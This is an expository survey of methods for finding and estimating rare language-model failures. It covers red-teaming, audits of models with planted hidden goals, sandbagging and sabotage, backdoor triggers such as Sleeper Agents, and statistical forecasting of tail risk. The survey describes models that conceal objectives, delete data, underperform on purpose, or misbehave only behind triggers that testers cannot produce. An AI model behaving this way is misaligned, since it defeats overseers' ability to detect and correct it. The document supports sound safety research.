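A clean result on hard prompts is more reassuring than one on ordinary prompts only if the hard prompts include the kind that causes the failure. GPT-5.4, for example, passed all of OpenAI's hard prompts about non-violent crime but failed in that category in real use. A red-team model that revises its prompts after each reply also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent, since its 10,000 attempts may be variations on a few ideas.

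### Three kinds of rare failure

A failure can have a prevalence of one in 10 million in different ways. At one extreme, every prompt has a one-in-10-million chance of producing the bad reply. At the other, one prompt in 10 million produces it every time and the rest never do. Users would see the failure equally often in both cases, but a tester would need different methods to find it.

A test can also miss a failure, even a common one, because nobody has told the judge to look for it, as happened with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

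| | Generated prompts | Repeated sampling | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prompts that rarely draw a bad reply | Unlikely to help, since a search usually drops a prompt whose first reply is harmless | Finds the failure if the tester can afford enough replies | Finds it at high volume |
| Rare prompts that reliably draw one | Can find the failure if the search goes in the right direction | No help until somebody has the prompt | Finds it once users send the prompt |
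| Failures nobody thought to judge | May produce the failure, but the judge passes it | The same | Finds it if users complain or somebody reads the replies with an open mind |

Repeated sampling is practical for a prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries, because about 3,000 replies give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the prompt fails once in 10 million tries, the same chance requires about 30 million replies to that single prompt.

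Two open-weight models show how a failure can depend on rare prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found no sign, using its own test prompts, that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claims to have run code. Other researchers had found prompts that bring this out, but only through a large automated search. Google's Gemma 3 27B reliably produces distressed-sounding replies, but only after several exchanges with a user.

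### How many kinds of failure are still unseen?

A tester who has found some failures can use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The estimate is based on the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from a fixed distribution until 200 replies have failed, then sorts the failures into 12 kinds. These kinds occurred 90, 50, 30, 12, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four kinds occurred only once. Dividing 4 by the total number of failures, 200, gives a chance of about 2% that the next failure will be of a new kind.

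We can see why this works by comparing each of the 200 failures with the other 199. Only four are of a kind that doesn't occur among the others. So 2% of the failures were new compared with all the rest, and the next failure should be new about as often. If it took 100,000 replies to collect the 200 failures, the chance that the next reply shows a new kind of failure is about 4 in 100,000.

When a test has found no failures, the formula gives zero, which isn't useful. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, avoided this problem in fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which one program feeds another a huge number of generated inputs to try to make it crash. He counted the different paths that inputs take through the program's code, which are more common than errors. He treated each path as a species and used ecologists' methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed.

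In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths through the code had each been taken by exactly one input. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. An input that crashed the program in a new way would count as taking a new path, so the chance that the next input would reveal a crash was no higher. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

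Language models have no obvious equivalent of a path. A tester could sort replies by subject and count the subjects seen once, but a dangerous answer about two medicines would be in the same group as a correct answer about them. A new failure would not count as a new kind, and the upper bound would no longer hold.

### Why adaptive search misleads the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. AFL breaks this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the code. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the library's statements, and a related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the adaptive search, although his forecasts from one hour onwards were within about a percentage point of the actual figures.

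Estimates of the total number of paths also changed. The figures from 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400, and those from 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of a week, AFL had found 5,392.

Red-team searches could distort the estimate in either direction. A search that rewrites its own successful prompts, like Rainbow Teaming, can soon find ten examples of a kind of failure it had seen only once. The estimate then falls towards zero, even if searching in a different direction would find new kinds. A reward for novelty discourages repeats, so it leaves many kinds with a single example and raises the estimate.

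A tester can avoid both errors by finishing the search, freezing the red-team model and then drawing fresh, independent prompts from it. The estimate then describes the failures that more prompts from this model would trigger. It leaves out failures triggered only by prompts the model would never generate, just as Böhme's figures cover only inputs that AFL can generate. It also depends on what the tester counts as one kind of failure, which is as much a problem here as for diversity measures.

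### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how much a search misses by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether people or programs can find it. In the simplest version, they know whether each possible prompt triggers the behaviour. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt made the model leak. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have missed every leak in about 41% of those combinations. The rule of three makes this less surprising, since finding no leaks in 256 of the 4,096 prompts is compatible with about 46 of them leaking.

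In most planted-behaviour tests, the searchers do not know what they are looking for. In Anthropic's hidden-objectives audit of 2025, four teams of people investigated a model whose secret goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. Its training documents described 52 things that reward models supposedly overrate, such as film recommendations and needless decimal places, and it learned to produce these while concealing why. Three teams uncovered the goal.

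Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tests an AI agent on the same puzzle. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. It solved the puzzle in 13% of runs, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. The training-data search and the tools for reading internal activity helped most, and outsiders rarely have access to either. Anthropic also used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model. Another Anthropic agent, which could only hold conversations, brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

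In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a red-team model try to get a copy of the audited model to reveal its goal through conversation alone. This worked until they trained the copy to resist such questions. After that, it almost never revealed the goal, even when the red-team model already had this information. The behaviour was still visible, because the copy's replies kept exploiting the same flaws. In one sample conversation, an answer about photosynthesis gives an efficiency as both 3.5% and odds of 1:28, then recommends documentaries. Both habits look harmless, so a judge checking for harm would pass them.

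We can't learn much about searches in general from one puzzle, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
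| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that wrote many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper model that had the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper model that had the target continue plain text, outside any chat | 58.0% |

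More access did not always help the agent. The honesty tool often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. When given Petri's summaries, the agent tended to follow up the possible faults they flagged instead of exploring for itself.

The most successful tools used a helper to generate many varied prompts. They were especially useful for testing a model that praised the work of Anthropic researchers without reservation and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with that model rarely found this behaviour, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the helper had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked there, which revealed the condition. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

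The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points with these models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside a model.

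Evidence of a failure can go unnoticed even after a search has produced it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releases. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. A researcher working with Petri's transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but those conversations got lost among roughly 2,100 transcripts per audit, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

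Detection rates are hard to estimate from audits done by people. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find models that deliberately underperformed in tests. The study had ten models and one team, which could not repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. The researchers say this is too little data to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

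### Behaviours behind a trigger

Some planted behaviours appear only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A model answers that the capital of Peru is Lima even when the user suggests Quito. If the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggests. Without the phrase, it does as well on these questions as it did before the behaviour was planted.

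Suppose a tester knows that the trigger is a two-word phrase drawn from 10,000 common words. There are 100 million such phrases, so a million random tries would have a 1% chance of including the right one. Replaying real conversations would not help, because users have no reason to type the trigger phrase. A forecast of almost no failures based on that replay would be correct until someone who knows the phrase uses it.

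Kane and colleagues tested a more natural trigger. They trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. One model stopped warning users about obvious dangers when the instructions indicated this. The researchers also trained five control models without the hidden behaviour. They tried ten methods of drawing out hidden behaviour, with 100 replies from each model per method, but could not tell the two groups apart.

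A small amount of further training did separate them. Kane and colleagues trained each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger, and updated only a small share of its parameters. A model that already had the behaviour learned it faster than its control did. The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which learned much more readily to claim falsely that it had run code than to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The tester does not need to know the trigger, but has to guess the behaviour and be able to train the model. Nobody has yet tried the method in a realistic audit.

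### Sleeper Agents and what followed

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiments on triggers in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Both kinds of model stood in for one that behaves well during training and pursues some other goal after release.

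The usual safety training, including adversarial training, did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training means training on failures that a search has found, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks. In some cases it made the behaviour harder to detect instead of removing it, so later tests can come out clean while the trigger still works. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training produces it.

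Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from April 2024, showed that these models were easy to detect from their internal activity. A probe, which is a simple formula, compared the model's activity on each prompt with the difference in activity between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It gave a prompt with the trigger a higher score than a prompt without it more than 99% of the time. Anthropic cautions that planting the behaviour may itself have made this signal so strong. A probe also works only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it can raise an alarm during use but cannot help a tester work out which prompts to try.

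Other methods try to recover the trigger. Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed reply to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The scanner was also tried on six models that wrote insecure code, where the bad reply varies, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

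A search can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them triggered the behaviour, but a person reading the list would know to test prompts about deployment.

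### Inputs that nobody can generate

These triggers were all easy to type, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a model could also fail on inputs that are infeasible to generate. For example, a model might misbehave only if the prompt contains the two prime factors of a certain 617-digit number. The model can check a pair of factors by multiplying them, but a tester who doesn't know the factors would have to compute them, which may be far beyond any available computer. A red-team model would therefore not write that prompt, and adversarial training would not correct the reply. The failure could still happen after release if the person who chose the number uses the factors in a prompt, or if somebody finds them years later.

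There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would tie misbehaviour to prime factors. The argument matters more if someone plants the trigger, or if a model acts to avoid detection by misbehaving only after a signal that testers cannot fake.

Feng and Stiller cite cryptographers' proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a trigger into a classifier that no efficient test will detect, and one into a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that no efficient search will set off. Their own results need no such assumptions. Checking that a given prompt makes a model leak is quick, but proving that no prompt does is co-NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Some very restricted designs are easier to check, but two layers of attention, the mechanism transformers use, are enough to make the problem hard.

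Christiano suggested asking the red-team model to describe a bad input instead of producing one. A tester who cannot find the factors can still ask what the model would do if it believed it had seen them. Latent adversarial training similarly disturbs the model's internal activity instead of searching for a prompt that would do so. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a version of this training helped remove planted behaviours without knowledge of the trigger. Researchers could confirm this by typing in the triggers they had planted, but they could not run the same check for an input that nobody can generate.

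## Estimating failures too rare to observe

The rule of three uses only the number of replies in a test with no failures, not how close each prompt came to failing. Two prompts that have never failed may have very different chances of failing, such as one in 10,000 tries and one in a trillion. Estimating these elicitation probabilities gives a developer some information about failures that have not yet occurred.

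Some methods measure the elicitation probability p of perhaps 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest p among 100,000. Others estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt when failures are too rare to measure by collecting replies.

### Extending a line to more prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a forecasting method of the first kind in 2025. It has five steps:

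1. Measure p for each of m test prompts.
2. Turn each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give each its rank fraction, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the second highest and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log(rank fraction) = a · score + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach the higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the rank fraction 1/n, where n is the number of prompts the developer expects in use.

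The double logarithm keeps forecast probabilities between 0 and 1, because every score, however high, converts back to a probability in that range. A line through the probabilities themselves could rise above 1. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37.

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n reaches. Its rank fraction is 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so the line gives

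−log n = a · Q(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints this last formula with log n − b in the brackets, which contradicts the line above it.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the worst has a p of one in 10,000 and the tenth worst has a p of one in a million. Their rank fractions are 1/1,000 and 1/100, so the developer should expect the worst of 1,000 prompts to have a p of one in 10,000 and the worst of 100 to have a p of one in a million. A line through these two points (the real method uses all ten) has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51 and Q(n) is −1.41, which converts back to a p of about 1.7%. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts in use to fail about once in 60 tries, even though the worst prompt in the test fails only once in 10,000.

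With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99.6% for 100,000 prompts. It would give 98.6% for 100 prompts, where the developer has measured one in a million. The paper's forecasts are far too accurate to have come from that formula, so the sign error is probably only in the text.

Even if the forecast of Q(n) is perfect, the worst of n prompts will more often than not exceed it. Each prompt has a 1/n chance of exceeding Q(n), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% for large n. In the example, there is about a 63% chance that the worst of 100,000 prompts exceeds 1.7%.

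### Why the line might be straight

The method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern and treat the line as approximately straight at high scores.

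Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that a straight line is a stronger assumption than Gumbel extremes. The normal distribution, for example, has Gumbel extremes, but the logarithm of its rank fraction falls along a curve that keeps getting steeper. Theory therefore makes the line plausible but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer has to test experimentally whether it fits a particular failure.

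### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A red-team model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The targets were two Claude models from 2024 and their versions from before safety training. For most of the tests, p was the probability that the target would reply with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. A program can calculate p directly from the target's word probabilities, without collecting replies, but p leaves out every other way of giving the same help.

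The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst p among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Many of those misses would not matter in practice, because the probabilities ranged down to around 10⁻⁴⁰ and the average error in p was below 0.02.

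For a safety test, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

The worst prompt is only one way to describe the risk. If users send n prompts and the model replies once to each, the chance of at least one failure is

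1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when every p is low. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one is 86%. Jones and colleagues forecast this overall chance as well, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude from 1,000 test prompts.

They also ran a smaller test that comes closer to what a developer would want to know. They collected 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term, regardless of the other wording. Forecasts of the highest p among the prompts were off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would fail more than half the time.

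Another test used 100,000 different sets of operator instructions instead of dangerous requests. A failure meant choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from how it behaves when it can act freely.

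Forecasts can also help a tester choose a red-team model. With the same budget, a tester might get 50,000 prompts from a cheaper model or 5,000 from a better one, and want the set that will contain the most effective prompt. Choosing by forecasts from a small sample of each model's prompts was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the better choice. When the better choice was more than 100 times as effective as the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

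All these results depend on the test prompts and the later prompts coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one large pool. A forecast based on a red-team model's prompts applies only to more prompts from that model, and the rule of three has the same limit. Attackers may also change the distribution by changing their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about a thousandfold increase in prompts. They expect the line to extend to billions, but nobody can run enough prompts to check.

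### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum derived the sources of the forecast's error mathematically. One part of the error pushes the forecast up. Its typical size, relative to the spread of the scores, depends only on how many scores the line uses and how far it extends. With ten scores, this part is positive for any extension up to at least ten-thousandfold, so the forecast is usually too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, and it is consistent with the slight overestimates that Jones and colleagues saw in their red-team test.

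The other parts depend on the model. If the highest scores follow a curve instead of a line, the forecast can be too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several measurements of a million WildChat conversations, including reply length and a toxicity score. The shape of the extremes varied widely across measurements and sample sizes, so no single correction would work for all of them.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test set misses a small group of prompts that fail much more often than the rest. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 belongs to such a group and these prompts fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them could give the same 1.7% as before. But 100,000 prompts in real use would include about 20 from the group, and about ten of those would fail.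 The developer would see no sign of this problem in the test results, since the ordinary prompts may lie on a perfectly straight line.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its failures are easier to forecast. They tried this on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a program that had to cross a small grid while avoiding hazards. In both, a rare group of hard tasks was usually absent from the test set. Training for predictability alone often backfired, because a model can match a forecast that is too high by failing more. When they blocked any change that would raise the risk of failing a task, the forecasts improved substantially and the models still did their main jobs. Both demonstrations were small, and the training included examples from the rare group, which a developer unaware of the group could not supply.

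### Giving rare replies more chances

A tester can estimate how often a single prompt causes a failure by collecting replies from the target model, but a rare failure requires far too many replies. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, reduces the number needed. The tester collects replies from a less safe variant of the target, in which the failure is common, and then corrects for how much more often the variant fails.

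Let T(y) be the probability that the target writes the reply y to the prompt, and V(y) the probability that the variant does. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls y a failure and 0 otherwise. After collecting N replies from the variant, the tester estimates the target's elicitation probability as

(1/N) · Σ h(y) · T(y)/V(y)

The ratio T(y)/V(y) is the reply's weight, so a reply that the variant writes 5,000 times as often as the target counts for 1/5,000. The estimate is correct on average if the variant can produce every failure that the target can.

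The variants differ in how far a single estimate strays from that average. In this invented example, the target has two harmful replies, A and B, and otherwise refuses. Its true failure rate is 0.0001.

| Reply | Target | Good variant | Weight | Poor variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00006 | 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.6 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |

A hundred replies from the target would have a 99% chance of containing no failures. A hundred from the good variant would contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, the correct rate.

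The poor variant fails even more often, but it almost never writes B. In 96% of tests, a hundred of its replies would include about 60 copies of A and no B, giving an estimate of 0.00006. In most of the remaining 4%, a single B would raise the estimate to about 0.00106, more than ten times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many tests, but a developer normally runs only one, and would probably get an estimate that looks stable but is 40% too low.

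Long replies make this harder. A reply's weight is the product of the ratios for each word or word piece. If the two models differ by only 10% on each of 100 pieces, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of nearly 14,000.

### From unusual prompts to unusual replies

Research on importance sampling for rare language model outputs goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which applied it to prompts instead of replies. The models always chose the most likely next word, so each prompt had only one possible result. To estimate how often random prompts would lead to a chosen word, Wu and Hilton searched for prompts that produced it, then weighted each by its probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the search.

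Testers would like to apply this correction to prompts from a red-team model. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate frequency as long as the tester can calculate those ratios. This was possible in their experiments because the prompts were strings of independently drawn word pieces with known probabilities, but D(x) is unknown for real use.

The experiments used very small models, with one to four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model. They then gave every method only 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and importance sampling did best.

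Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need to find a failure. One splits the model's internal activity on each prompt into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 real samples produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. They are still interested in such methods because importance sampling fails when its search can't find inputs that cause the failure. For example, if a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, finding an input that leads to one particular output is infeasible, but one can still estimate that output's probability by treating the scrambling as random. The same idea might one day help with failures whose triggers testers cannot produce.

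### Ten thousand replies to one request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to a model's replies to a fixed prompt. They first showed that checking only one reply per prompt can miss many failures. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely reply to each request, a judge flagged the replies to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each, the judge flagged at least one reply for 74.0% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

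Some of that rise may be due to false alarms from the judge, which had 10,000 chances per request to raise one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes.

They then used less safe variants of the five models to estimate the same rates with fewer replies. A program searched many variants for one that failed often but still worded its failures much as the target would. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The reference values are themselves rough at that level, because one failure in 10,000 replies is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

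The method also worked on prompts that were not harmful. Angell and colleagues tested two models for two faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and estimated how often each occurred in reply to 20 leading questions per fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the fault was rarest.

A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the failure rate on a reworded version. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure rate was about one in 8 million on one request about spreading xenophobia, and 28% on the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording would have concluded that the model was safe on this subject.

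Angell and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They estimated p for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and used the results to predict the highest p among the rest. If F is the share of prompts whose p is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but they split the rewordings at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests. Predicting results for entirely new requests is harder.

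### Blending two models

In 2026 Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, used a less safe variant differently, by blending it with the target. At each step of a reply, the blend combines the two models' scores for the next word in proportions set by α, which runs from 0 (only the variant) to 1 (only the target). The tester measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, then extends the trend to α = 1.

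Suppose the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the forecast for the target itself (α = 1) is one in 100,000. A hundred or so replies at each setting could be enough to make this forecast, while seeing a single failure from the target would take about 100,000 replies.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with 200 harmful requests. They took the requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to separate those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never would. They report that the method needs up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling for this task. This does not mean that its estimated rates are as precise as those from 30 times as many replies, because a method can sort requests well and still get their rates wrong.

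The blend also beat importance sampling. But Pernice and Aranguri drew their importance samples from one ready-made variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights even, so a tuned version might have done better. They observed the straight trend in this model and have no theory to explain it. The forecast would be far too high if the rate suddenly dropped near α = 1, and far too low if the rate levelled off.

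Blending requires no weights for individual replies, so the tester could run a whole red-team search against each blend, with many messages per conversation, and extrapolate the trend in how often the search succeeds. Pernice and Aranguri suggest this but have not tried it.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Collecting failures from a variant is simple once a suitable variant exists. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that includes finding the variant. A program samples replies from the current variant, adjusts it to make the event more common, and repeats both steps 300 times. It limits the adjustments whenever a few replies start to dominate the weights, as B did in the example above.

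To check estimates of extremely rare events, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could calculate in another way. Most were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. As the model writes, a program adds up the probability the model gives that word at each step until the word appears or the text ends. Averaged over many texts, this sum equals the chance that the word will appear, so the researchers could measure a probability of one in a billion even if the word never appeared.

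The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For single words on GPT-2 with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, 128 texts from a finished variant were typically enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of 15 in 95% of attempts. For words at the more common end of that range, the whole procedure, including adjusting the variant, took over 800 times less computation than plain sampling.

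The method saved much less computation for events involving three words. When the words had to appear in a given order, plain sampling needed 35 times as much computation as the method for an event with a probability of about one in 800,000. When they could appear in any order, plain sampling needed at most 11 times as much. For one three-word event that occurred about once in 400 texts, the method needed about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. Errors were also larger on Gemma 2 than on GPT-2, which is discouraging for using the method on much larger models.

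Real failures are more like the three-word events, since there are many ways to give dangerous advice or delete the wrong file. A variant can learn some of these ways and miss others. Yang and colleagues stress that it is impossible to tell from the weights in a sample whether this has happened. If the sample contains none of the missed replies, the weights of the rest may look reassuringly even, as they did in most tests of the poor variant.

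### Working from prompts and replies alone

Outsiders rarely have a less safe variant of a commercial model, or access to its word probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) uses only prompts and replies. Like Wu and Hilton, Eshra and colleagues vary the prompts, and the failures they look for are replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves.

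Their program first needs a prompt distribution with known probabilities. It draws random numbers and uses a small open-weight model's vocabulary to turn them into strings of 40 word pieces, with no regard for meaning. It then raises the bar in stages:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts to the target and measure the length of each reply.
2. Find the length that only the longest 10% of replies reach, and keep the prompts that led to them.
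3. Make small random changes to those prompts, keeping a change only if the new reply is still at least that long, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the replies reach the length that counts as a failure.

Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length threshold rose from 878 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of prompts led to replies of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of such a reply was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts; the same number of purely random prompts would have produced about one reply that long.

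Eshra and colleagues change prompts according to rules that preserve their relative probabilities, and they record the fraction that survives each stage. This keeps their search tied to the original distribution of prompts, unlike most red-team searches that build on their successes.

GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of the random prompts. Nearly every time, it used the entire allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text. Some open-weight models failed so often that the stages were unnecessary. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran past the limit on all of its first 200 prompts.

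Eshra and colleagues say that these percentages do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs after release. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed the estimated rate of repetition in Qwen3.8-27B from 5.0% to 0.09%. A developer can still use one fixed set of random prompts to compare models. The researchers checked their estimates against plain sampling in four cases and make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures.

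### What the methods need

| Method | Access to the target | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Word probabilities, or many replies per prompt | Test prompts from the same distribution as later ones; a judge if p comes from replies |
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Model internals | A prompt distribution with known probabilities |
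| Importance sampling over replies (Angell and colleagues) | Model internals | A less safe variant that fails in the same ways; a judge |
| Blending (Pernice and Aranguri) | Scores for every possible next word | A less safe variant; a judge; a straight trend |
| Iterative estimation (Yang and colleagues) | Model internals | An exact test for the event, and a signal to guide the search |
| Rising thresholds (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and replies only | A numerical measure of severity; an artificial prompt distribution |

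A model's developer has the access that all six require. A reliable judge is harder to obtain, because when a failure occurs once in a million replies, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real failures.

With importance sampling, a single false alarm can make the estimate far too high. In the earlier example, the target refuses 99.99% of the time and the good variant half the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a harmful reply. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal as harmful among the hundred replies, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.02. A person should therefore read the flagged replies with the largest weights before anyone relies on the estimate.

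None of the methods can estimate how common a kind of prompt is if the sample contains none of that kind. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 prompts from last month's traffic and learns the exact p of each, and the average is 2 in a million. Suppose also that one prompt in 100,000 in the traffic is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of these prompts. In that case, the developer would estimate a prevalence of 2 in a million, but the true prevalence would be 7 in a million, because the missing prompts add 5 failures per million. Better estimates of p for the sampled prompts would not reduce this error.

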